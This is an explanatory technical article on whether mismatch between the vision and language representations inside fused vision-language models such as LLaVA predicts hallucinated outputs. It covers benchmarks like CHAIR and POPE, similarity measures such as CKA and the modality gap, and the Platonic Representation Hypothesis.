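# Can Mismatch Between Vision and Language Representations Predict Unfaithful Outputs?

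## What is a fused vision-language model, and when is its output unfaithful?

A fused vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text and replies in text. It combines two existing networks: a vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors (lists of numbers), and a large language model, which continues text. A small trained component between them, called an adapter, converts the encoder's vectors into input the language model can use. Liu, Xue and colleagues describe this three-part design as typical in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024).

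The two large networks usually learned separately and from different data, so they may organise the same things differently. For example, the encoder can give two scenes similar vectors while the language model gives their descriptions very different ones. Researchers can measure this mismatch. Fused models are also prone to describing things the image does not show, and several research groups suspect that the mismatch is partly responsible. If they are right, measuring the mismatch inside a model could warn of errors that people otherwise find only by checking the answers against the images.

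### From image to answer

Much of the research on this question uses LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant) or its successor, LLaVA-1.5. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first, and *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the second. Both are far weaker than the strongest models of 2026, but their code and data are public, their design is about as simple as a fused vision-language model's can be, and training the larger LLaVA-1.5 takes roughly a day on one machine with eight graphics processors. This makes it practical to build and compare dozens of variants.

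Suppose the input to LLaVA-1.5 is a photograph of a woman on the phone. The model works with images of 336 by 336 pixels. Its vision encoder, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, divides the image into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch. The encoder combines information across patches, so the vector for a patch of sleeve also reflects the arm and the phone near it.

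The language model cannot take these visual vectors as input directly because its own input vectors are longer, with 5,120 numbers each in the 13-billion-parameter version. The adapter converts them to the right length. In the original LLaVA, it did this by multiplying each visual vector by a single matrix W. At these sizes, W holds about 5.2 million numbers, a tiny fraction of the whole model. LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network. Both adapters keep the number of vectors the same, and *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives the result for the 13-billion-parameter model as a table of 576 by 5,120.

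The model converts the user's question to vectors more simply, by looking up a fixed vector for each word or word fragment (a token) in a table. It joins these vectors to the 576 visual ones and passes the whole sequence through its layers. A short question adds only a dozen or so vectors, so the image takes up most of the sequence. Unlike the text vectors, which must come from the table's 32,000 entries, a visual vector can lie anywhere in the space.

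The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. The probability of an answer is a product:

p(answer | image, question) = p(x₁ | image, question) × p(x₂ | image, question, x₁) × …

Every token after the first depends on both the image and the words already written. A phrase like "sitting on a" makes some next words likely whatever the picture shows, and nothing in the formula ensures that the image outweighs the earlier words.

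Training has two stages. In the first, the LLaVA team froze the vision encoder and the language model and trained only the adapter, on 595,000 image-caption pairs (558,000 for LLaVA-1.5). The adapter is trained to raise the probability that the frozen language model assigns to the correct caption. No part of this objective rewards a visual vector for resembling the vector of a word such as "woman" or "phone", so any agreement this stage produces between the two spaces is a by-product.

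In the second stage, called visual instruction tuning, the encoder stays frozen while the adapter and the language model are trained on questions and answers about images. LLaVA used 158,000 such examples, which GPT-4 wrote from human captions and the coordinates of labelled boxes around objects, without seeing the images. LLaVA-1.5 used a broader mixture of 665,000 examples. Because this stage changes the language model, anyone who measures mismatch has to decide whether to compare the encoder with the original language model or the tuned one.

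Other fused models are built differently. In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) studied several of them, including LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, whose second training stage also trains the vision encoder, and Llama 3.2 Vision, which feeds image information into the language model through additional attention layers instead of placing it in the sequence of tokens. The choice of encoder also matters, because CLIP was trained on images paired with captions and so had already learned something about language before it was attached to a language model. For a cleaner test, in one experiment in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) replaced CLIP with an encoder trained only to classify images.

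### Two meanings of "alignment"

People who build these models often call the first training stage "alignment". In AI safety, the same word means getting a system to do what people intend. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large Vision-Language Model Alignment and Misalignment*, distinguish representational alignment, the correspondence between visual and textual representations inside the model, from behavioural alignment, which they define as accurate, factual and consistent responses to images. The safety sense of behavioural alignment is broader than theirs. For example, a model that reads a holiday photograph accurately and then helps a stalker work out where the subject is staying is faithful to the image but does something most people would not want.

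A model could have representational alignment without behavioural alignment, or the reverse. During instruction tuning, a language model might learn to make excellent use of visual vectors that look nothing like its word vectors. Another model might have closely matched representations but make little use of the image once it is halfway through a sentence. Shu and colleagues regard the two kinds of alignment as inherently connected, and they prefer to call errors in the output "misalignment" rather than "hallucination". That term makes the connection sound true by definition. Whether poorly matched representations go with unfaithful answers is an empirical question, and asking it requires separate terms for the two.

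### When the image does not support the output

An output is unfaithful when the image does not support it, which is also called a grounding failure. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) divides such errors in image captions into intrinsic ones, which get something in the image wrong, and extrinsic ones, which nobody could verify from the image. If the image shows a woman standing and talking on the phone, "a woman sitting on a bench" is an intrinsic error, and "a woman calling her sister" is an extrinsic one. The second caption is unfaithful even if she was calling her sister, because the image does not show whom she called.

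Researchers also sort grounding failures by whether the model got an object, an attribute or a relation wrong. Shu and colleagues give the example of a green apple on a table. A model may fail to recognise the apple, call it red, or describe it as floating in the air. Object hallucination, where the model names something that is absent, gets the most attention, largely because it is the easiest to check. Checking for absent objects misses subtler errors. The LLaVA team showed their model a photo of a fridge containing yoghurt and strawberries and asked whether there was any strawberry-flavoured yoghurt. The model said yes, wrongly combining two foods that were both in the fridge.

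Errors of reasoning or world knowledge don't by themselves make an output unfaithful. A model that reads every price on a receipt correctly but adds them up wrong has made an arithmetic error. Another of the LLaVA team's test questions asked for the name of the restaurant that served a bowl of ramen, and a model can see the bowl clearly without knowing the restaurant. The distinction is harder to draw when a model's knowledge overrides what it sees. Gideoni and colleagues discuss a test that shows models a three-legged chicken and asks how many legs it has. A model that answers "two" is right about chickens in general, but its answer is unfaithful because the picture shows three.

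A model can answer a benchmark question wrongly for reasons ranging from skewed training data to low image resolution, and the wrong answer alone does not show which reason applies. A study of mismatch therefore needs comparison tasks on which mismatch should matter less. Gideoni and colleagues used two, a set of abstract shape puzzles and a test of spatial reasoning.

### Scoring faithfulness

The older of the two standard tests is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It compares the objects in a generated caption with the objects known to be in the image, and it has two versions:

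CHAIRi = absent objects named ÷ all objects named

CHAIRs = captions naming at least one absent object ÷ all captions

The test covers 80 kinds of object from COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. A program makes each word in the caption singular and maps synonyms onto the 80 categories, so "player" becomes "person". An object counts as present if it appears in either COCO's object labels or its human-written captions for that photograph. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone inflated the hallucination rate, because people leave things out of captions and the labels omit things people would name.

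In their own example, one captioning model described a photograph as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." The caption names three objects, a person, a phone and a bench, but the photograph contains no bench, so CHAIRi is 0.33 and CHAIRs is 1. A second model wrote only that a woman was talking on a cell phone, and scored 0 on both. Together, the two captions name five objects, one of them absent, so CHAIRi for the pair is 0.20 and CHAIRs is 0.50. CIDEr, a common measure of how closely a caption resembles human ones, is higher for the caption that mentions the bench, at 0.87 compared with 0.54.

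CHAIR does not measure errors in colours, positions or anything outside its 80 categories. Its score also depends heavily on caption length. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, prompted the original LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". Average length rose from 64 words to 91, and the share of captions that mentioned an absent object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. A model can improve its score just by mentioning fewer objects, so *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) recommends also reporting F1, which penalises omitted objects as well as absent ones.

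Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) as a more stable alternative, in which a model answers yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The original version used 500 COCO images with six questions each, three about objects that were present and three about objects that were absent. Absent objects were chosen in one of three ways. Random sampling picks any absent object, popular sampling picks those most common across the dataset, and adversarial sampling picks those that most often appear with the objects in the picture, such as a fork when the picture shows a plate. Adversarial questions are the hardest. The accuracy of InstructBLIP, the best model in that study, fell from 88.7% on random questions to 74.4% on adversarial ones.

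POPE results are usually reported as F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that were right) and recall (the share of objects present that got a "yes"). Half the correct answers are "yes", so a model that always answers "yes" scores an F1 of about 67 with an accuracy of 50%. In Li and colleagues' adversarial test, the original LLaVA answered "yes" 99% of the time and scored 67.0. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored 84.2 on adversarial questions in its creators' evaluation.

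Li and colleagues checked whether two models' yes/no answers about objects matched what the models wrote unprompted. The "no" answers almost always did. In its captions, InstructBLIP mentioned none of the 1,303 objects it had answered "no" about, and MiniGPT-4 mentioned five of 1,445.

A more serious problem is that POPE inherits mistakes in COCO's labels. *RePOPE* (2025) re-annotated the images and found that the corrected answers noticeably changed the ranking of models. POPE has also become easy. *ReactBench* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) argues that the older tests no longer separate the best models, and offers harder ones. One of its tasks edits out an object that normally accompanies another, such as the wheels of a skateboard, and then asks about it. Qwen3.5-27B, a recent open-weight model, got 48% of those questions right, so grounding failures persist even if scores on the older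 tests suggest otherwise. Yet researchers still commonly report POPE and CHAIR results on LLaVA-1.5, as *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (November 2026) does.

### Four meanings of "predict"

The claim that mismatch predicts unfaithful output can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may say very little about the rest.

Prediction can mean ranking models, where those whose vision encoder and language model match better would make fewer errors. Gideoni and colleagues tested this by training 37 LLaVA models with differently pretrained vision encoders, then comparing each encoder's match to the language model with the finished model's benchmark scores. Researchers usually summarize such comparisons with a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. R-squared is the share of the variation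 in one quantity that a fitted statistical model accounts for using the other. For a simple straight-line fit, it is the correlation squared, so a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half the variation unexplained.

It can also mean ranking concepts or inputs within a single model, for example by forecasting that the model will do worse on umbrellas than on dogs, or on one batch of photographs than another. In a second experiment, Gideoni and colleagues removed certain concepts, including pizza and umbrellas, from the paired image-text training data, then tested whether the fused model could name things that its vision and language components had each already learned. This forecast is about particular concepts, but it is limited because the researchers chose which concepts to withhold and did not rank them by measured mismatch.

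Flagging a single answer is harder. A detector gives each answer a score, and the standard measure of its quality is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty answer scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. A single mismatch score for a whole model can't flag individual answers, even if it ranks models well, because every answer from that model gets the same score. AUROC does not depend on how rare errors are. If 50 answers in 1,000 are wrong, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones produces 40 correct flags and 190 false ones.

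A detector's weak result on the original POPE may also be partly due to errors in the benchmark's labels. *SpecLook* (2026), which scores whether a model's quick answer is reliable enough to accept, reached an AUROC of 80.5% on the original labels and 89.6% on corrected ones, with the same answers. Of 234 accepted answers that had counted as wrong, 137 were right and another 41 concerned ambiguous questions.

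Finally, "predict" can mean forecasting the effect of an intervention, namely that reducing the mismatch will reduce errors. None of the other three kinds of evidence establishes this. For instance, cluttered photographs might cause both a high mismatch score and many mistakes, in which case lowering the score would not remove the clutter that causes the mistakes. Gideoni and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown misalignment can lead to failures, but not yet that repairing it reduces them.

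## How is the mismatch between vision and language representations measured?

Researchers measure mismatch on a set of captioned images. The vision encoder turns image i into a vector xᵢ, the language model turns its caption into a vector yᵢ, and a formula compares the two collections of vectors. Common formulas measure whether the two collections lie in the same place, whether they have the same shape, or whether the language model can use the information in the image vectors. Two networks can match well on one of these measures and badly on another.

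Four items are enough to show this. Suppose a language model represents captions A, B, C and D as the corners of a square, and consider two possible sets of vectors for the matching images.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Images, shifted | (6, 0) | (4, 0) | (5, 1) | (5, −1) |
| Images, swapped | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |

In the shifted case, the images form the same square as the captions, but five units to the right. In the swapped case, the images occupy the same four points as the captions, but B and C are swapped.

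### Do the vectors lie in the same place?

The simplest measure is the squared distance between the average image vector and the average text vector:

g = (1/n) Σ xᵢ − (1/n) Σ yᵢ

mean gap = ‖g‖²

*When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (Sato, Kiyama and colleagues, 2026) uses this squared form. Other papers report the unsquared distance or the angle between the two averages, so published gaps are not always on the same scale.

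In the shifted case, the averages are (5, 0) and (0, 0), so the gap is 25. In the swapped case, both averages are (0, 0) and the gap is zero, although two of the four images coincide with the wrong caption. The averages don't depend on which image belongs with which caption, so the gap can be zero even when the mismatch is serious. The gap also doesn't measure how captions rank against each other for a given image. Sato and colleagues point out that a model that classifies an image by choosing the most similar label depends on that ranking. When they moved CLIP's image and text vectors steadily closer together on average, its classification accuracy first improved and then fell.

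The size of a gap also has to be judged against how spread out the embeddings are. A gap of 1 is large between two tight clusters but small between two clusters that are each 10 units across. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed the Relative Modality Gap, m ÷ (m + s), where m is the average distance between an image and its own caption, and s is the typical distance between two images or between two captions. It runs from 0 to 1 and, unlike the mean gap, depends on which caption belongs to which image.

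In a fused model, the image and text vectors pass through dozens of layers together and change at each one, so there are many places to measure a gap. The Modality Integration Rate (MIR), which Huang, Dong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Deciphering Cross-Modal Alignment in Large Vision-Language Models with Modality Integration Rate*, adds up the separation over all the layers of the language model. The calculation collects every visual and text vector at a layer k and then rescales them, because vectors tend to get longer in deeper layers. It multiplies both kinds by the same factor:

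αₖ = 1 ÷ (average length of the text vectors at layer k)

This makes the average text vector one unit long. Scaling each kind separately would erase any difference in length between visual and text vectors, which is especially large in the early layers and is part of what Huang and colleagues wanted to measure. After removing vectors of extreme length, they compute the Fréchet distance between the two clouds at each layer, a quantity that researchers also use to compare generated images with real ones. MIR is the logarithm of the total:

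MIR = log Σₖ [ ‖μᵥ − μₜ‖² + Tr(Σᵥ + Σₜ − 2(ΣᵥΣₜ)^½) ]

Here μᵥ and μₜ are the average visual and text vectors at layer k, so the first term is the squared mean gap again. Σᵥ and Σₜ are covariance matrices, which describe how widely each cloud spreads and in which directions, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The second term is zero when the two spreads are identical. They are identical in both four-item cases, so the Fréchet distances there are 25 and 0, the same as the mean gaps. If the images instead formed a square twice the size of the captions' square, around the same centre, the mean gap would still be zero but the Fréchet distance would be about 1.33.

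MIR also doesn't depend on which image goes with which text. Huang and colleagues computed it for LLaVA-1.5 on 100 COCO images, first with the images' own captions and then with unrelated news text, and got similar scores. Their default procedure pairs photographs with news articles. They regard this as an advantage because the score describes the model and hardly depends on the sample. But it is a serious limitation for studying grounding failures. If a model swapped its representations of umbrellas and pizzas and left the overall distributions unchanged, its MIR would stay the same. MIR is also summed over layers, so it doesn't show where the separation occurs. In most of the models they examined, the separation was largest in the first few layers and had mostly closed by the middle ones.

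A more demanding test of location asks whether each image lies near its own caption. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors:

cos(x, y) = x·y ÷ (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Researchers can average it over matched image-caption pairs or use it to test retrieval. One retrieval measure is recall at K (R@K), the share of images whose own caption is among the K captions most similar to the image.

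In the swapped case, the average cosine is 0.5 and R@1 is 50%, because images A and D retrieve their own captions while B and C retrieve each other's. In the shifted case, the average cosine falls to about 0.10 and R@1 to 25%. All four shifted images lie to the right of the origin, so caption A is the closest in angle to each of them. These measures therefore penalise a difference in position even when the shapes match perfectly.

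Retrieval can still be accurate when the gap is large, however, because it depends only on which caption ranks highest. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) compares several ways of training CLIP further on COCO. With the standard training objective, the average image and text vectors were 0.88 apart and R@1 from image to caption was 75.8%. A modified objective reduced the distance to 0.12 but left R@1 unchanged.

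Cosine scores, retrieval scores and the mean gap all require image and text vectors with the same number of dimensions in a common space. CLIP produces such vectors, but LLaVA's separate image encoder and language model do not, so researchers can apply these measures to LLaVA only after its adapter has converted the image vectors.

### Where does the modality gap come from?

In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) discovered the modality gap in CLIP and similar models. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which both output vectors of length 1 in a shared space. When they plotted the vectors for 5,000 COCO images and their captions, the image and caption vectors occupied completely separate regions, even though CLIP is trained to bring each image close to its caption. The average image vector and the average caption vector were 0.82 apart. They found similar gaps in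 models trained on videos, medical images and protein sequences.

Their explanation starts with the untrained neural network, whose random weights map all inputs into a narrow cone of directions. In an untrained image network, pairs of outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. The cone's direction depends on the random weights, so two separately initialised encoders start with different cones, even if they receive the same data.

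Training then fails to bring them together. CLIP uses a contrastive loss, which for image i is:

loss = −log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ/τ) ]

The sum covers all the captions in a batch, and the loss is low when the image is much more similar to its own caption than to the others. A matching term compares each caption with all the images in the same way. If every similarity between images and captions fell by 0.3, the numerator and denominator would shrink by the same factor and the loss would stay the same. The loss therefore depends on relative similarity, and it can be low even when the image embeddings as a group are far from the caption embeddings. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity count. CLIP's final value is 0.01, at which a caption whose cosine similarity to the image is 0.05 higher than another's is about 150 times as probable.

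Liang and colleagues also argued that the loss maintains a gap. When they moved CLIP's trained image and text vectors towards each other, the loss rose. At higher temperatures, it no longer did. They also trained two models from scratch on COCO at CLIP's temperature. In the one with ordinary random weights, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In the other, they rotated the text vectors before training so that the gap started at 0.04, and it grew to 0.75. They concluded that initialisation and the loss both contribute to the gap.

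Schrodi and colleagues argue that the main cause is that a photograph contains far more information than its caption. The image encoder has no way of determining which details the caption mentions. A picture of a large blue car might be captioned "a car", "a blue car" or "traffic on Main Street". This limits how closely the encoder can match images to captions. Once it reaches that limit, training can lower the loss only by making images less similar to the wrong captions, which pushes the two clouds apart.

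To test this, they made a dataset of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and other attributes. They kept the images the same and changed how many attributes the captions listed. The more attributes the captions listed, the smaller the gap was after training. When the captions listed everything, training closed even a large initial gap, which is hard to explain if the starting cones are the main cause. They also trained CLIP models on 12 million web images with full, half or quarter captions, and again fuller captions gave smaller gaps.

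Other experiments produced a gap without any difference between images and text. In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) removed the previously suggested causes from training, still found a gap, and proposed calling it a "contrastive gap". Mager and colleagues gave two image encoders identical starting weights and trained them to match two altered copies of the same handwritten digit. At a temperature of 0.01, the encoders' average outputs were 0.75 apart, and a simple classifier always identified which encoder had produced a vector. At temperatures of about 0.09 and above, the distance was about 0.07 and the classifier did no better than chance.

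A gap formed in the digit experiment even though neither encoder had systematically richer input, so unequal information is not necessary for a gap. But the experiment doesn't refute Schrodi and colleagues' proposed mechanism. Each copy of a digit had its own random rotation, cropping and noise, so one encoder's input couldn't be inferred exactly from the other's, and perfect matching was still impossible. Mager and colleagues also assume in their mathematical analysis that some wrong matches will always outrank the right ones. At a low temperature, those errors greatly increase the loss, and the encoders can reduce it by squeezing all the similarities into a narrow range. In a small simulation by Liang and colleagues, the resistance to closing the gap also vanished once they removed the mismatched pairs. These findings are consistent with a gap forming when the temperature is low and some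 errors are unavoidable. Captions that leave things out would be a common source of such errors.

Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, disagree about the role of the loss. They proved that, with unlimited data and sufficiently flexible encoders, the contrastive loss is lowest when every image vector coincides with its caption's vector and the gap is zero, even if the two kinds of vectors start in separate cones. According to their theory, the gap remains if image vectors and text vectors collapse into different subspaces, each leaving some of the available dimensions unused. They observed this collapse in CLIP. But the theorem assumes the collapse and doesn't explain it. It also assumes ideal encoders, which make none of the errors that the low-temperature explanation depends on.

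These explanations concern models trained with a contrastive loss, so they don't directly apply to LLaVA. LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder but replaces the text encoder with a language model that wasn't part of CLIP's training. The training of LLaVA's adapter doesn't directly push image and text vectors together or apart. Huang and colleagues nonetheless found a clear separation between the two at the input to LLaVA-1.5's language model. The gaps in CLIP and LLaVA may have different causes even if they look alike in a plot.

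### Do the vectors have the same shape?

Two networks might place the same items in different regions, or in spaces with different numbers of dimensions, and still agree about which items are alike. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures this kind of agreement. It takes the similarity of every pair of images according to the vision encoder, and of every pair of captions according to the language model, then compares the two sets of similarities. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* as a way to compare layers and networks. In its most common, linear form, the formula is:

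CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are tables of image and text vectors, with one row per item and each column's average subtracted. The bars denote the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. A score of 1 means the two sets of similarities match exactly, except possibly in overall scale.

In the shifted case, subtracting the average removes the shift, leaving two identical squares and a CKA of 1. In the swapped case, A is opposite B in the text vectors but opposite C in the image vectors. YᵀX is then a two-by-two table with entries 1, −1, −1 and 1, whose squares add up to 4. XᵀX and YᵀY each have 2s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so each has size √8, and CKA is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5.

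Without the subtraction, the score for the shifted case would drop from 1 to about 0.03. In *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025) describe how CKA derives from kernel alignment, an older measure that omits the subtraction.

CKA is therefore unaffected by position, by design. It is also unaffected by rotation, reflection and overall size, but it changes when a representation is stretched along one direction. If the images formed the same square as the captions, but stretched tenfold from left to right, CKA would be about 0.71. Kornblith and colleagues chose this sensitivity to stretching deliberately. They proved that a score unaffected by every reversible linear transformation cannot distinguish between representations once each has at least as many dimensions as there are items. They also argued that the relative size of directions is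 meaningful, because it tends to be similar across networks trained from different random starts. In fused models, however, an adapter that multiplies by a matrix can undo a stretch exactly, so a low CKA may reflect a mismatch that does not harm the finished model.

Unlike MIR, CKA depends heavily on which image is paired with which caption. Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?*, compared DINOv2, a vision encoder trained without text, with a separately trained sentence encoder on 5,000 COCO images and captions. CKA was 0.72 with the correct pairs. It fell to 0.46 after they shuffled 20% of the pairs, and to 0.01 after they shuffled them all.

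CKA describes a whole set of items, but Maniparambil and colleagues adapted it to score a single pair. They start with a reference set of correctly matched images and captions, add one new image and one candidate caption, and recompute CKA. The right caption should produce a higher score than a wrong one because it fits the pattern in the reference set better. The score depends on the reference set as well as the new pair.

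Every pair of items contributes to ordinary CKA, including pairs that have nothing to do with each other. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give the example of an orange and Bill Gates. Two networks may disagree about exactly how dissimilar these are without differing in any way that matters. They preferred a mutual nearest-neighbour score, which checks only whether the networks agree about each item's closest neighbours:

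score = (1/n) Σ |S(xᵢ) ∩ S(yᵢ)| ÷ k

S(xᵢ) is the set of k items whose image vectors are nearest to that of image i, and S(yᵢ) is the set of k items whose caption vectors are nearest to that of caption i. The formula counts how many items the two sets share.

With k = 2, the neighbours of caption A are C and D. In the swapped case, the neighbours of image A are B and D, so the two sets share one of their two items. The same is true for the other three items, so the score is 0.5. This is the lowest possible score here, because any two pairs drawn from the three remaining items must overlap. Matching images to captions at random would give 2/3 on average. The chance level depends on k and the number of items. Huh and colleagues used k = 10 with 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia, for which chance is about 0.01.

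The score ignores the order of the k neighbours, how far away they are and everything beyond them. Two networks could group dog breeds in the same way even though one places dogs closer to cats and the other places them closer to lorries. The score would miss this difference if k were small. Huh and colleagues also describe an intermediate measure that applies the CKA calculation only to pairs of items that are near neighbours in both spaces. This measure becomes ordinary CKA when k is large enough to include every item.

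How the vectors are prepared partly determines which differences affect the score. The nearest-neighbour formula gives 1 for the shifted case because a shift leaves all distances within the square unchanged. But Huh and colleagues first scale every vector to length 1, which here puts images A and B at the same point and lowers the score to 0.75. They also averaged over each caption's tokens to get a single vector, compared all the layers, and kept the highest score. Gideoni and colleagues used the same nearest-neighbour measure for their 37 LLaVA models.

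Like the artificial swapped case, real models can place images and text in a shared space but give them different neighbourhoods. Schrodi and colleagues averaged the vectors for each class in several image collections, then compared how the image and text encoders of CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP, ranked the other classes by nearness to each one. They used a distance that is 0 for identical rankings, 1 for reversed ones and 0.5 on average for random ones. Nine of the ten results were within 0.01 of 0.5. Moving one cloud of vectors onto the other cannot remove this difference.

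Here are all the scores for the two four-item cases:

| Measure | Shifted | Swapped | Depends on correct pairing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared mean gap | 25 | 0 | No |
| Fréchet distance (one layer of MIR) | 25 | 0 | No |
| Average cosine of matched pairs | 0.10 | 0.5 | Yes |
| R@1, image to caption | 25% | 50% | Yes |
| CKA | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Mutual 2-nearest-neighbour score | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

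The first four measures rate the shifted case as the worse match, and the last two rate it as perfect.

### Can the language model use the image vectors?

For a fused model, it matters which mismatches an adapter can correct. An adapter could repair the shifted case by subtracting (5, 0) from every image vector. In the swapped case, no adapter limited to a matrix multiplication and a shift can make the images match the captions. The midpoint between images A and C is the same as the midpoint between images B and D, and such an adapter would keep those midpoints together, but the corresponding caption midpoints are different. A two-layer adapter like LLaVA-1.5's is nonlinear and might fit these four items, though it would also have to work on images that weren't in its training data.

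Insulla and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, kernel alignment limits how much accuracy a model can lose when it receives another network's representations through a trained linear map, a procedure called stitching. But none of the geometric scores involves running the language model to find out what it does with an image. (MIR does run it, but only to collect vectors.) The A score, from Yang, Zhai and colleagues (2024), in *Law of Vision Representation in MLLMs*, measures this more directly. It is the average log-probability that the language model assigns to the tokens of the correct caption:

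A score = (1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | f(I), y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

In this formula, yₜ is the caption's t-th token, T is the number of tokens, and f(I) is the vectors the adapter produces from image I. The best possible score is 0, which would mean the model gave every token a probability of 1. A score of −2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.14 per token.

To compare vision encoders, Yang and colleagues trained a new adapter for each one, as in LLaVA-1.5's first training stage, then averaged the score over 100 images from the adapters' training data. The visual vectors can lie anywhere and have any shape, as long as they help the language model predict the caption. The score therefore depends on the quality of the encoder, the adapter's training and the language model's abilities, so a poor score could be due to any of the three.

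It is also nearly the same quantity as the loss that the adapter was trained to reduce, with the sign reversed. Huang and colleagues developed MIR partly because this loss kept falling as they gave the adapter more training data, even after the finished model had stopped improving. Yang and colleagues instead held the training data fixed and varied the encoder, so the two results don't contradict each other.

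The A score has two weaknesses as a guide to faithfulness, and both follow from its formula. First, it gives every token equal weight, but many tokens are easy to guess from the words before them. Suppose a model gives nine tokens in a ten-token caption a probability of 0.9 each, but gives the word "umbrella" only 0.01. The A score is about −0.56, equivalent to a fairly high 0.57 per token, even though the model assigns almost no probability to the one object that the image was needed to identify. Second, the score covers only the correct caption. A model could assign a fairly high probability to "a woman talking on a phone" and still assign a higher one to a caption that puts her on a bench that isn't there.

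## How reliable are the similarity scores?

CKA and the mutual nearest-neighbour score each reduce a comparison of two networks to one number, but that number also depends on the number of images, the captions, and the size of the vectors. This affects how far the scores can be trusted to predict unfaithful outputs. It also affects a prominent claim, based largely on such scores, that the mismatch between vision and language will fade as models grow.

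### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality even when they learn from different data, for different purposes and from different kinds of input. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. Photographs and captions are like two sets of shadows of the same world, so a network that learns enough from either should represent the same things as similar.

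Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect image and text networks to develop similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also argue mathematically that, in an idealised world where every event produces exactly one image and one description, two images occur together exactly as often as their descriptions do. Some training methods make similarity reflect how often things occur together, so in that world an image network and a text network trained this way would learn the same similarities. Real captions leave a lot out, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover this case and that the missing information may limit how closely the networks can agree.

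"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared language and vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, using the mutual nearest-neighbour score with k = 10. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to match the vision models more closely. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the paper left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference.

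If the hypothesis is right, mismatch and any grounding failures it causes should both decrease as models grow, without anyone having to repair the failures. Huh and colleagues suggest that language models may make fewer false statements with scale if their training data are diverse and lose little information about the world. Gideoni and colleagues argue instead that the mismatch will persist at any scale.

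### Why a larger gallery is a stricter test

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries but searched for their neighbours in galleries (sets of candidate items) of up to 15 million pairs. The score between the vision encoder DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1.

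Suppose the query is a photograph of a sports car. A gallery of 1,024 items may contain only one other car, and both networks will pick it because nothing else is similar. In a gallery of millions, the vision encoder can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption that names the same model of car. Both matches are good, but they are different items, so the score falls. Ten neighbours make up about 1% of the small gallery and less than a millionth of the large one, so the same formula tests much finer distinctions in the large gallery.

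Koepke and colleagues compared pairs of vision encoders and pairs of language models in the same way, to check whether the test had become too hard for any two networks. The scores for these pairs stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. At k = 1 they fell by at most half, while the score between vision and language fell about fiftyfold. The vision-language score of 0.008 is still far above chance, but two networks with the same representation would agree at every level of detail.

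When Koepke and colleagues kept k at 1% of the gallery size, the score hardly changed as the gallery grew. The networks' representations share broad neighbourhoods but differ in which items are closest. The fall at small k persisted when the researchers tried other networks, reselected the best layers for each gallery size, and replaced the Wikipedia captions with descriptions of about 500 words.

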